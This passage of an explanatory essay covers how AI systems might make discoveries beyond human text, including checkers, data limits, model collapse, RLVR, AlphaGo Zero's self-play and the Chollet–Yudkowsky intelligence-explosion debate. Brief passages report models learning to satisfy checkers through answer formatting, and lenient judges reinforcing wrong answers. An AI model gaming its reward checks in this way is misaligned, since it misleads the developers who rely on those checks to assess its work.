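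The unit distance proof partly meets Wolf's standard. It linked two distant fields, contradicted what most experts believed and gave mathematicians a method they could use elsewhere. But Wolf also wanted models to ask questions nobody had thought of, and in each of these mathematical cases people had posed the question, often decades earlier. Mullainathan's own experiment supports the doubt about new theories. His team gave an AI model the orbits of many simulated planetary systems, all of which obeyed Newton's law of gravity, and the model came up with a different wrong law for each system.

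### Why mathematics came first

Patel's example of a missing discovery was a medical cure, but the first major discoveries came in mathematics. One reason is that mathematicians have a good *checker*, meaning something outside the model that can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For example, a proof checker such as Lean rejects a false step even if it looks convincing.

Checking matters most when a model fails often. If a model with the success rate of DeepMind's agent wrote a plausible proof for each of the 353 problems, nine would be right and 344 wrong. An expert who needed a day to check each proof would take about 39 days on average to find a correct one. If the model writes its proofs in Lean, a computer can check them quickly, so a company can run the model on a whole list of problems and keep only the successes. Developers can also use checkers to train models, which gives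 fields with good checkers a second advantage.

AI output accumulates when there is no way to check it. In Quanta Magazine, Bloom complains about AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages, submitted by people who cannot judge them, that nobody will ever read. Even when a computer has confirmed a proof, people may not understand it. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers, was proved in November after AI models had made partial progress over several months. Radar Digital noted that the proof, developed with Claude, had passed certification but still lacked a complete human explanation.

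The successes in history fit the same pattern. Breen advises historians to look for problems where experts agree on the question, the evidence is digital, and someone can clearly prove or disprove an answer. Codes meet the last condition because a wrong key produces gibberish. The Yale album met it only after Humphries obtained the diary, so the result took a person's request to an archive as well as the model's 22 minutes.

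In physics and medicine, checking an idea often requires an experiment. Strassler points out that AI might invent seven theories of quantum gravity without anyone knowing which, if any, describes our universe. Swanson connected fish oil with Raynaud's disease using only a library, but finding out whether fish oil helped patients took a clinical trial. If a model could propose a thousand such treatments in a day, doctors would still have to run a thousand trials or choose which few treatments to test.

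## Learning after human text runs out

The models that solved these problems had trained on much of the public web, and their successors have no comparable new source of human text. Developers may run out of unused text, or a model may have learned all it can from the text it has. The first can happen before the second, because models usually fail to retain facts that appear only once.

### How much text is left

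The best-known estimate of the supply is a forecast by the research organisation Epoch AI, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024). The researchers estimated that the indexed web held 510 trillion tokens, with a plausible range from 130 to 2,100 trillion. They based this on the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages, and the average plain text per page, about 7,000 bytes. Only 10 to 40 per cent of that text is good enough for training, but developers can use that portion several times. After adjusting for both, they put the effective supply at about 300 trillion tokens.

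The largest training sets at the time held about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. Four more years at that rate would bring them to about 330 trillion, which fits the forecast's median date of 2028 for using up the supply. The forecast range was 2026 to 2032, or somewhat earlier if developers trained small models on unusually large amounts of text. Villalobos and colleagues expected progress to continue anyway, through other kinds of data and more efficient training.

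By late 2026 the supply had not obviously run out. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model on 45 trillion tokens of text and images, with seven text-only tokens for every one from material with images. That is below the 2.4-fold trend, which would have predicted about 58 trillion. But comparing 45 trillion with 300 trillion overstates how much text is left, because the larger figure counts repeated use. If 10 to 40 per cent of the indexed web is usable, it contains between 51 and 204 trillion distinct usable tokens, and one or two more doublings of the training data would use up most of them.

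Other supplies of human text are hard to use. Social media and messaging apps each hold roughly a quadrillion tokens, but training on private messages would be a grave breach of privacy. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that even this text would delay the limit by only about a year and a half. Ten million people typing full time could write 70 trillion words a year, but their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars. Some website owners have also begun to block the programs that collect training text.

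### Using the same text again

Developers can also train on the same text several times. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained small models for up to 16 passes and trained others once on various amounts of new text. By comparing them, they could work out how much new text would have given the same result as the repetition. Suppose four passes through 10 billion tokens produce as good a model as one pass through 28 billion. The 30 billion repeated tokens then improved the model as much as 18 billion new ones would have, so each is equivalent to 0.6 of a new token.

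In their main experiment, a token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a new one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of new ones after four or five passes in models with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes in models with 300. More repetition can do harm, and about a quarter of the repeated runs with a direct comparison ended up worse than a single pass through the same text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) likewise found that after too many passes its models began to *overfit*, fitting the details of their training text so closely that they predicted new text less well.

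Larger models reach this point sooner on the same amount of text. The best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. The leading models are far larger, though they also have far more text. Some techniques help models learn more from a fixed amount of text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites gains from penalising models for fitting their text too closely, and from combining the predictions of several models.

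Another option is to have a model rewrite the text. *It's All Training* (2026) presents SYNTH, a training set based on 58,698 Wikipedia articles. Helper models turned about 80 million tokens of source text into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers. The paper compares a model with about 600 million parameters, trained only on SYNTH, with two otherwise identical models, one trained on Wikipedia itself and the other on educational documents. All three were trained with the same amount of computation. The SYNTH model scored 16 to 17 percentage points higher on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points higher on open-ended ones, although the other two had received extra training in answering questions.

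Rewriting adds few facts about the world, but it presents each fact in many wordings and as the answer to many questions, which makes the fact easier to learn. The comparison overstates what rewriting alone can do, because the helper models had learned from a stronger language model, and SYNTH passed on some of that model's skill. The SYNTH models were also weak on tests of broad web knowledge, since the helper models could only rewrite articles in the collection.

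For a similar reason, DeepSeek removed poor machine translations and the output of weaker models from its training set. It called them "implicit duplication" because they mostly restate what the set already contains.

### Training on a model's own output

OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. If a model could improve simply by training on its own output, the supply of text would never run out.

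Training a model on an unlimited sample of its own output leaves it unchanged. Suppose a model that is asked for the capital of Australia answers "Sydney" 70 per cent of the time and "Canberra" 30 per cent. The sample will contain the two answers in those proportions. Training adjusts a model to predict its training text as well as possible, and the best prediction for this text is the 70/30 split the model already produces. The same is true of everything else it writes, because no other model could predict its output better.

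Real samples are limited, so a model that trains on its own output changes, but not in a useful direction. An answer with a 1 per cent probability has a 37 per cent chance of never appearing in 100 samples. If it doesn't appear, a model fitted exactly to those samples would give it no probability, and that model's successors could not recover it. Biologists call the equivalent process genetic drift, in which rare gene variants can disappear from a small population by chance even when they are useful. Mistakes can also build up, because an error that happens to be common in one model's output becomes part of the next model's training text.

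The result is known as *model collapse*. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) traces the idea to Shumailov and colleagues, whose best-known paper on it appeared in 2024. They analysed a simple case in which someone fits a bell curve to data, draws new data from the curve, fits another curve to that data, and so on. The spread of the curve shrinks towards zero, until every new value is almost the same. Language models trained repeatedly on model output similarly produce more uniform and less realistic text.

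*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) objects that such studies replaced the old data in each generation, whereas in practice old web pages remain available as model-written text accumulates. When the researchers kept the original data and added each generation's output to it, their models did not collapse. They also proved, for a simplified mathematical case, that the error stays below a fixed limit no matter how many generations follow.

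When each generation adds its data to the old data, the total error stays limited because each new batch makes up a smaller share of the collection. If successive generations add errors of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the total never exceeds 1.65. If every generation instead replaces the old data and adds an error of 1, the total after 100 generations is 100.

Other researchers dispute how much protection this gives. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* reviews arguments that collapse persists even with a mix of real and synthetic data, or that keeping old data only delays it, so each generation may need fresh human data. An error can also stay below the mathematical limit and still be too large. Even if the original data prevent collapse completely, they only protect what the model inherited and don't add to it.

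Developers can also filter the output. *No Model Required* (2026) tests a filter that selects text by how unpredictable its word sequence is. After six rounds of training on model output, models trained with the filter used 42 per cent more distinct three-word sequences than those trained without it. The filter preserves variety, but an unpredictable sentence can still be false. For a model to learn that Australia's capital is Canberra, something has to reject text that says it is Sydney.

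### What a checker adds

Suppose a model gets a certain kind of problem right one time in ten, and a checker keeps only the right answers. Training on those answers raises the probability of a right answer from one in ten towards certainty. Narrowing ten equally likely possibilities to one takes log2 10, or about 3.3 bits, of information. Each kept answer therefore carries about 3.3 bits that came from the checker rather than from the model's own sampling.

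If the chance of a right answer is p, each kept answer carries log2(1/p) bits. Rarer successes carry more bits, but the model needs more attempts to get each one.

| Chance of a right answer | Bits per kept answer | Average attempts per kept answer | Bits per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 in 10 | 0.15 | 1.1 | 0.14 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 10 | 0.33 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 |

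A model thus learns fastest from problems it solves some of the time. If it never succeeds, the checker has no correct solutions to keep. These figures are also upper limits on the amount of useful information, since some of the bits apply only to the problem at hand.

This is an inefficient way to learn. In pretraining, each word can supply several bits of information, while one attempt at a hard problem may take thousands of tokens and supply less than one bit. But the gains can build on each other. Once a model reliably solves problems that it used to solve one time in ten, its success rate on some harder problems may have risen from one in a thousand to one in ten, so it can learn those next.

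Developers apply the idea through *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. The model typically attempts each problem 8 or 16 times. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs tests on the model's code. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

RLVR requires more problems rather than more text, and models can help supply them. DeepSeek describes a group of AI agents that turn public software projects into training tasks. One agent picks a point in a project's history and designs a task, and another writes the tests and removes any traces of the solution. Several agents then attempt the task, while a separate one looks for errors and ways to cheat. DeepSeek attributes essentially all the gains from this stage of training to better tasks and environments rather than better algorithms. Human-written code is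 therefore used twice, since a model first learns to predict it and later practises on problems made from it.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers still dispute whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this using *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, it solves it within k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Pass@1 measures reliability, while pass@256 shows roughly what share of problems the model can solve at all.

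Researchers compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In a hard mathematics competition, the base model could also solve almost every problem that its trained version solved.

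An example with two problems shows how both results can be true. Suppose the base model solves problem A half the time and problem B 2 per cent of the time. After training, it solves A 95 per cent of the time and never solves B. Its average score on one attempt rises from 26 to 47.5 per cent. But over 256 attempts, the base model would almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model would solve only A.

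A base model could also reach a right answer by luck, with faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on the hardest school-level problems that the models had solved. The base model had produced at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems. They concluded that RLVR as practised at the time made models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but narrowed the range of problems they could solve. Training a model on a stronger model's written reasoning did widen that range.

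*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a different explanation for the fall in pass@256. A model that solves a problem in one of eight attempts probably has around a 1 in 8 chance of success each time, so it would almost certainly succeed within 256 attempts. More training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied, so that it no longer solves some other problems. On two sets of hard problems, the last 15 of 20 rounds of training raised pass@1 only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

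Chen and colleagues also tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some of them became solvable during training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When they trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult tests. They then designed a method that focuses mostly on such problems. The table compares it with a standard method on four mathematics and science tests.

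| Test | Base, 1 attempt | New method, 1 attempt | Base, 256 attempts | Standard RLVR, 256 attempts | New method, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5% | 75.6% | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5% | 37.1% | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| MinervaMath | 24.4% | 37.1% | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4% | 9.9% | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

The new method clearly avoids the losses, but these figures are weaker evidence that it adds abilities. On three of the tests, pass@256 hardly differs from the base model's. The larger gain, on AIME 2025, amounts to three more problems solved out of 30. The base model might also be able to solve some of the problems described as "unsolvable" because it failed them 256 times. If it had a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it would still fail all 256 attempts about 77 per cent of the time. The main experiments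 used one base model with 7 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

Later work supports parts of both positions. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changed which answers models gave but not how they internally represented errors in arithmetic reasoning. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites experiments in which models learned to combine skills from pretraining in new ways, and theoretical work showing that the base model often must already have some chance of producing the right kind of answer. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes an intermediate view, that RLVR improves reliability on problems a model can already solve but may produce new behaviour at the edge of its competence.

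A model can start solving new problems just by making fewer mistakes. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of reasoning falls exponentially with its length. If a proof takes 100 steps and one wrong step ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes the proof about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99 per cent per step, it succeeds more than one time in three, even though it has learned no new kind of step.

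Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how many attempts the base model gets. As Yue and colleagues acknowledge, even a program that picks tokens at random would eventually write every correct proof if given an astronomically large number of attempts. The claim that a solution was "already in" the base model is therefore meaningful only if the model could find it with a realistic amount of computation. By that standard, the base models behind the long proofs of 2026 could well be unable to find those proofs on their own, but nobody has published the comparison that would show this.

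The losses also matter. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) notes that repeated attempts with a checker are most useful on problems a model rarely solves. Open research problems are usually of this kind, so a developer looking for discoveries should care about pass@256 as well as pass@1.

### Learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025), two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, make the most ambitious case for going beyond human text. They predict that AI will move from an "era of human data" to one in which agents learn mostly from the results of their own actions and become superhuman. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* connects the essay with Sutton's 2019 "bitter lesson" that the biggest advances in AI have come from general methods that use a lot of computation rather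 than from building human insight into programs.

They too expect imitation to level off near human performance, because the knowledge needed to go further is not in the data. Experience does not have this limit, because an agent attempts harder things as it improves and so produces more useful data. The agent should also learn from measured consequences, such as a patient's heart rate or a student's exam result, instead of a person's opinion of whether its plan looks good. Measurement can show that a new idea works even if a human judge would mark it down.

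The arithmetic of checkers supports much of this, since real-world results supply information that no existing text contains. Villalobos and colleagues also thought that models would probably have to learn from real-world interaction at some point to surpass human knowledge of the world. But an agent learns almost nothing from attempts that always fail. A language model that has learned chemistry from the written record can propose syntheses that sometimes work, whereas a random list of reagents would hardly ever produce anything useful. Experience therefore adds to inherited knowledge more easily than it replaces it, at least where the space of possible actions is as large as in chemistry.

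Experience also takes time. If one experiment in ten succeeds and each takes a week, an agent with one lab bench waits ten weeks on average for its 3.3 bits. It can shorten the wait with more benches or a good simulation, but a simulation is only as reliable as the knowledge that people or machines put into it.

### When nobody can score the answer

Many answers can't be checked by a program, which can't confirm that a research plan is promising or that an essay is well argued. For these, developers most often use a *reward model*, which is trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer people would prefer. Another language model can also judge answers, sometimes using criteria written by experts. If a claim should match a source, the judge can compare the two. Developers can also learn from users' complaints, and DeepSeek uses reports of failures to build new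 training tasks.

These substitutes carry information from outside the model, but most of it is human judgement. A reward model trained on chemists' preferences can pass on some of their taste, including taste they never put into words, but it cannot detect when the chemists are wrong.

A judge's mistakes do the most damage on hard problems. Suppose a judge accepts every right answer and 5 per cent of wrong ones. If the model is right one time in ten, then out of 1,000 attempts the judge accepts 100 right answers and 45 wrong ones, so 31 per cent of the accepted answers are wrong. If the model is right only one time in a hundred, the share is 83 per cent. Training then makes the problem worse, because it reinforces the kinds of wrong answer the judge tends to accept. Even a simple program that checks mathematics can reward the wrong thing. Chen and colleagues suspect that part of the early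 gain from RLVR comes from models learning to format their answers as expected.

An engineer who doubts a judge's verdict on a new design can test the design by building a prototype. Testing in a game such as Go takes almost no effort, because the rules determine who has won, and a program can play millions of games against itself.

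## Learning Go with and without human games

Go is a rare case where we can see how much the human record helps, because the same company built some programs that learned from recorded human games and others that learned from the rules alone. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board wins. A player has about 250 possible moves each turn and a game lasts about 150 moves, so there are roughly 10^360 possible sequences of play, compared with about 10^123 in chess.

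Chess programmers had long written human advice into their programs as explicit rules. Go is so subtle that nobody found rules that worked well, according to *Learning to Play* (2026). Go programs had to learn from databases of human games or, later, by *self-play*, in which a program learns from the results of games against itself.

### Starting from human games

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe the first version of DeepMind's AlphaGo. They took 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games between strong amateurs and trained a network to predict each player's next move. Training took about three weeks. The best network predicted 57 per cent of moves in positions it had not seen, compared with 44.4 per cent for the best earlier program. A copy of the network then played about 1.3 million games against earlier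 versions of itself in a single day. After this training, it beat the original in more than 80 per cent of games.

AlphaGo also needed a network to estimate who was winning, and the human record was too small for that. A network trained on the human games memorised their results, so its error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. Silver and colleagues instead generated 30 million self-play games and trained on one position from each. This made the errors almost equal, at 0.226 on the training data and 0.234 on new positions.

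During a match, AlphaGo looked ahead through possible continuations, using one network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. A network trained only to imitate people was better at suggesting moves than a copy strengthened through self-play. Silver and colleagues presume that this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. Language models can similarly lose variety when they train on checked answers.

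AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, although Fan won two of five informal games with shorter time limits. In March 2016, a stronger version, AlphaGo Lee, won 4–1 against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

### Starting from the rules

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. Its single network gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Its parameters start out random, so its first moves are random too.

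Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations that look ahead along promising lines. This search usually finds a better move than the network would choose alone. Training then adjusts the network to predict the moves the search chose and the actual winner of the game. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats. The search and the rules of Go add information in every round. Without them, the model would be training only on its own output and would learn nothing.

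AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. A second version, with a larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games and beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. AlphaGo Master had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

Neither score isolates the effect of dropping human games. AlphaGo Zero had a better network design than AlphaGo Lee, and Silver and colleagues found that two changes to the design each added about 600 points of *Elo*, a rating scale on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75 per cent of games. AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it had the same network design and learning method as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. However, it also used hand-written features that AlphaGo Zero lacked, so the human games may not be why it was weaker.

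Silver and colleagues ran a cleaner test by training a network of the same design only to predict human moves. This network was stronger at first, but the self-play network overtook it within 24 hours. The human-trained network still predicted professionals' moves better, getting 54.3 per cent right against 49.0 per cent for the self-play network. Silver and colleagues write that it was also better at predicting who would win professional games, but in their table its error on this is larger, 0.207 against 0.177.

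This test shows that self-play beats pure imitation, but not that human games are useless as a starting point, because the human-trained network never went on to play against itself.

### Patterns it found again and patterns it dropped

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people know about Go, including opening strategy, endgame play and how to keep a group of stones alive. After three hours of training it greedily captured stones, as human beginners do, and after 19 hours it had learned the fundamentals. It also found five standard corner sequences, called *joseki*, that professionals often play.

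AlphaGo Zero later abandoned some of these human patterns. After 47 hours, the corner sequence it played most often was the 3-3 invasion, which professionals also favour, but it later preferred a variation that nobody had known. It also learned in a different order from humans. Ladders, which are chases that can run across the whole board, are among the first things human players learn, but AlphaGo Zero understood them only much later. The designers of the original AlphaGo had built in a calculation of whether a ladder would work.

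The overlap suggests that much of the human knowledge was sound, since a learner with no access to it arrived at the same ideas. But inheriting that knowledge saved at most a few days for a program that could play millions of games.

### Chollet and Yudkowsky

AlphaGo Zero soon became evidence in a dispute about whether AI could rapidly improve itself far beyond human ability. The AI researcher François Chollet argued against this in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He wrote that human intelligence lies mostly in civilisation, including its books, tools, mathematics and institutions, and that "a smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape". He thought an AI with a superhuman brain in a human body in today's world would probably achieve no more than a clever person does. In his view, better AI would come from civilisation as a whole, so no single system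 would far surpass it.

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He pointed out that people store the art of Go as Chollet describes, in old games and living masters, and that even the most talented person could not reinvent it alone and then beat a professional. AlphaGo Zero did so in three days. Yudkowsky saw no reason why a more general system could not similarly overtake what people know about reasoning and science. He added that civilisation also had to teach itself, since "we didn't learn from aliens".

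The computer scientist Boaz Barak took a position between them. He agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains why some individuals changed history, but he thought that simulating a large population of average people at high speed would accelerate discovery. He also thought that science already speeds up because each advance supplies tools for the next.

Yudkowsky's example shows that a single system can get far beyond what civilisation has achieved on at least one problem. He challenged Chollet's defenders to say what makes other problems different, and the way AlphaGo Zero learned suggests an answer.

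### What three days of self-play involved

AlphaGo Zero made up for its lack of inherited knowledge by playing 4.9 million training games. Each move took about 0.4 seconds, so a game of 150 moves took about a minute. Played one after another, the games would have taken more than nine years, so the program had to play about 1,100 at once to finish in three days. A person who played ten games a day for 50 years would complete about 180,000 games. AlphaGo Zero played about 27 times as many.

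Yudkowsky's reply gives an example of when this exchange is worthwhile. A coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time. One forecaster knows this from the start, while another knows nothing and uses Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of heads after M heads and N tails as (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). The second forecaster begins at 50 per cent, but after 73 heads in 100 flips the estimate is 74/102, or 72.5 per cent, so the first forecaster's advantage has almost gone.

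The advantage from human games mattered only during the early trials. In Go, an early mistake wastes a minute of computing. If every trial is a bridge that might fall down or a drug that might harm patients, people most need to get the early trials right. A laboratory with 1,000 benches would also need about 94 years to run 4.9 million experiments that each took a week.

### Why Go suits self-play

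Go has exact rules, a computer can simulate it perfectly, and the final position determines the winner. Most design problems have none of these three features. A simulation of a bridge is only as accurate as the knowledge used to build it, so a search through millions of designs may pick one that scores well because of an error in the simulation. A bridge also has no single measure of success like winning, because its designers have to balance cost, safety, appearance and ease of repair.

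Go also gives a beginner something to learn from, because one side wins even when both players move at random. As both sides improve, each still faces an opponent at the right level. But in chemistry, a learner that starts from nothing may never succeed. The same is true in mathematics, despite its exact rules, because random symbols almost never form an interesting proof.

AlphaGo Zero also started with some human knowledge. Silver and colleagues list what they supplied, including the rules, a scoring method, the grid shape of the board and the fact that rotating a position does not change its value. They took the network design from research on image recognition. Chollet could fairly say that civilisation built the learner, even though it did not need civilisation's knowledge of how to play Go well.

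### Beyond Go

The method also works on other games. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied a more general version, AlphaZero, to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, training a separate copy for each game with almost identical settings. With 5,000 specialised chips generating its training games, AlphaZero overtook the leading chess program, Stockfish, after four hours and the leading shogi program after less than two. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

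AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. What AlphaZero had learned let it skip most of the moves that Stockfish had to examine. Self-play had therefore produced knowledge that shortened each later search, as inherited knowledge does for human designers.

The video game StarCraft II also has exact rules and a winner, but it was harder to learn from scratch. Players see only part of the map and make thousands of small decisions while building an economy and an army. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the game's top league in 2019, but it began by imitating recorded human games, and later training penalised it for straying from human play. A perfect simulator and a clear winner may therefore not be enough for learning from scratch when useful strategies are hard to find by chance.

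Silver and Hassabis (2017) announced the Go results in *AlphaGo Zero* and hoped that similar techniques would help with other "structured problems" such as protein folding. DeepMind's AlphaFold later predicted protein shapes very accurately, but it learned from structures that people had already determined by experiment.

Self-play has also been used to train language models. In Absolute Zero, a system from 2025, a model sets itself programming problems and tries to solve them, while ordinary software runs the code to check the answers. The "zero" refers to the fact that people supply no problems for this stage. However, the model has already been pretrained on human text and code, so it can write sensible problems and sometimes solve them from the start.

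### What people can learn from AlphaZero

People can learn things that a machine discovered without human help. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that AlphaZero's network developed many human chess concepts during training, although it had never seen a human game. This overlap may make AlphaZero's other ideas easier to teach to people.

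In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach some of those ideas to four top grandmasters. They searched AlphaZero's internal calculations for patterns that led to particular plans. They kept a pattern only if it contained something absent from human games and another AI system could learn it from examples. Each grandmaster solved puzzles based on three or four of these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same patterns.

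| Grandmaster | Right before studying | Right after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The percentages are based on 12 puzzles per round for three of the players and 16 for the fourth. Together, the four improved from 13 right answers out of 52 to 24. In one puzzle, AlphaZero's plan was to provoke a small weakness near the opponent's king so that it could later give up its queen for a knight and a bishop, a trade human players learn early not to make.

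All four players improved, but the study had no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's solutions, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. The study also counted an answer as right only if it matched AlphaZero's move. Some players mentioned that move in their notes but rejected it, perhaps because they trusted more familiar strategies. The study failed to teach one concept, which involved giving up material for space. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before studying the concept, but missed it in another afterwards.

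## Keeping discoveries and passing them on

A discovery adds to the stock of knowledge only if others can still use it later. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's chess plans can forget them, and then no one benefits from what they learned. AlphaZero stored its discoveries in one network's weights, but language models run as many separate copies, and what one copy discovers does not automatically reach the others.

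### The ratchet

The psychologist Michael Tomasello compared human culture to a *ratchet*, a toothed wheel with a catch that lets it turn forwards but not back. People copy an improved tool closely enough to preserve it, so the next generation can improve it again. Other primates also learn from each other, but their innovations rarely build up.

How much a society can accumulate depends on how well each generation remembers what it learned from the last. Suppose each generation invents 10 techniques and passes on 90 per cent of those it knows. The society's stock levels off at 100 techniques, because at that size it loses 10 per generation, as many as it invents. If each generation passes on 99 per cent, the limit rises to 1,000. The Polar Inuit lost the ability to build kayaks when an epidemic killed the people who knew how.

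AI systems already have some parts of the ratchet. Models produce new results, and software can copy a model's weights perfectly. But the weights normally stay fixed while the model works, so a copy that discovers something has no built-in way to pass it to the others.

In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said that language models had no real equivalent of culture, meaning a growing body of knowledge that models write for their own use. He asked why one model could not write a book for other models to read. Researchers have since built several systems in which models do something similar.

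### Five channels

A finding can pass from one copy to another in at least five ways, listed below with rough times. For comparison, a person needs about 20 years of education to reach a doctorate, and every student starts from the beginning.

| Channel | What it keeps | How errors come to light | Time to reach another copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working context | Everything in the current task, until it ends | The model rereads its work or runs a test | Seconds, if software copies the text |
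| Notes and skill files | Whatever the writer thought worth recording | The advice fails when an agent tries it | Seconds |
| Further training of the same model | Facts and habits, in the weights | Developers test the model before and after | Hours to weeks |
| Training data for the next model | Findings that appear often enough | Filters, checkers and people reject bad examples | Months |
| Papers and proof libraries | Results with their evidence | Reviewers, repeat experiments or a proof checker | Seconds to look up, once published |

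The *working context* is the text a model can process at one time, which can run to hundreds of pages. A model can work out a method in this context and use it for the rest of the task, but loses it when the conversation ends. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this limitation to anterograde amnesia, a condition in which people cannot form new long-term memories.

Saving notes is an easy remedy. In *Forage V2* (2026), agents write down lessons after each run, and later agents receive them as advice they can ignore. The system never overwrites an entry, so a later mistake cannot erase a good lesson. *When AI Agents Learn from Each Other* (2026) describes communities of agents that share *skill files*, reusable procedures that other agents can install and refine.

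Notes help only if the models that read them use them sensibly. In an example from *Prosaic Continual Learning*, Claude ignored an irrelevant note about an apple, while another model, Kimi K2.5, always found a way to mention it. Many notes also never leave the system that produced them, so according to *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (2026), new agents keep rediscovering solutions that agents elsewhere already have.

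Further training puts a finding into the weights of every copy, so each can use it without having to read it. But training on new material can weaken older abilities, so developers have to retest the whole model. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that in June 2025 Patel considered models' inability to learn continually a major bottleneck and did not expect a solution within a few years.

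Developers can also save findings for the next model. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* describes a hypothetical in which Anthropic collects records of its agents' successful programming work and adds them to the training of a new model each month. This would preserve methods that many agents use. But models retain little of what they see once, so the new model might not learn a discovery that appears in only one record unless someone restated it in many forms.

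Papers and proof libraries pass findings to people as well as models. Reviewers take months and still miss errors, but once Lean has accepted a proof, a model can use the theorem without checking it again. Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended, or whether the theorem is worth knowing.

### Generations of artificial learners

*Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment with simple agents rather than language models. The agents had three tasks: learning a sequence of digits, visiting goals in an unknown order, and finding a short route between cities whose positions they could not fully see. Each new agent could watch the best agent of the previous generation, but less and less often as it learned. It earned rewards only for its own performance, not for copying.

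Chains of agents did better than a single agent with the same total experience, both when each generation trained new weights and when it learned only within its working memory. When agents trained new weights on the route task, two generations beat a single agent that had trained for as long as five generations, but later generations improved little.

Some of the advantage came from starting afresh. Long-trained agents tended to settle on their early habits. Cook and colleagues found that resetting part of an agent's network also helped, even without a previous generation to watch, and that combining resets with learning from a previous generation worked best. On the digit task, agents accumulated less when their demonstrators were too accurate, apparently because the agents relied on copying and explored too little.

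Language models can pass on explanations as well as demonstrations. In *Language and Experience* (2025), 10 generations of agents played 10 games, and each generation left messages for the next. Performance rose in every game that the first generation had not already mastered, though in two games later players sometimes did worse than earlier ones. A message describing one good strategy might steer readers away from another.

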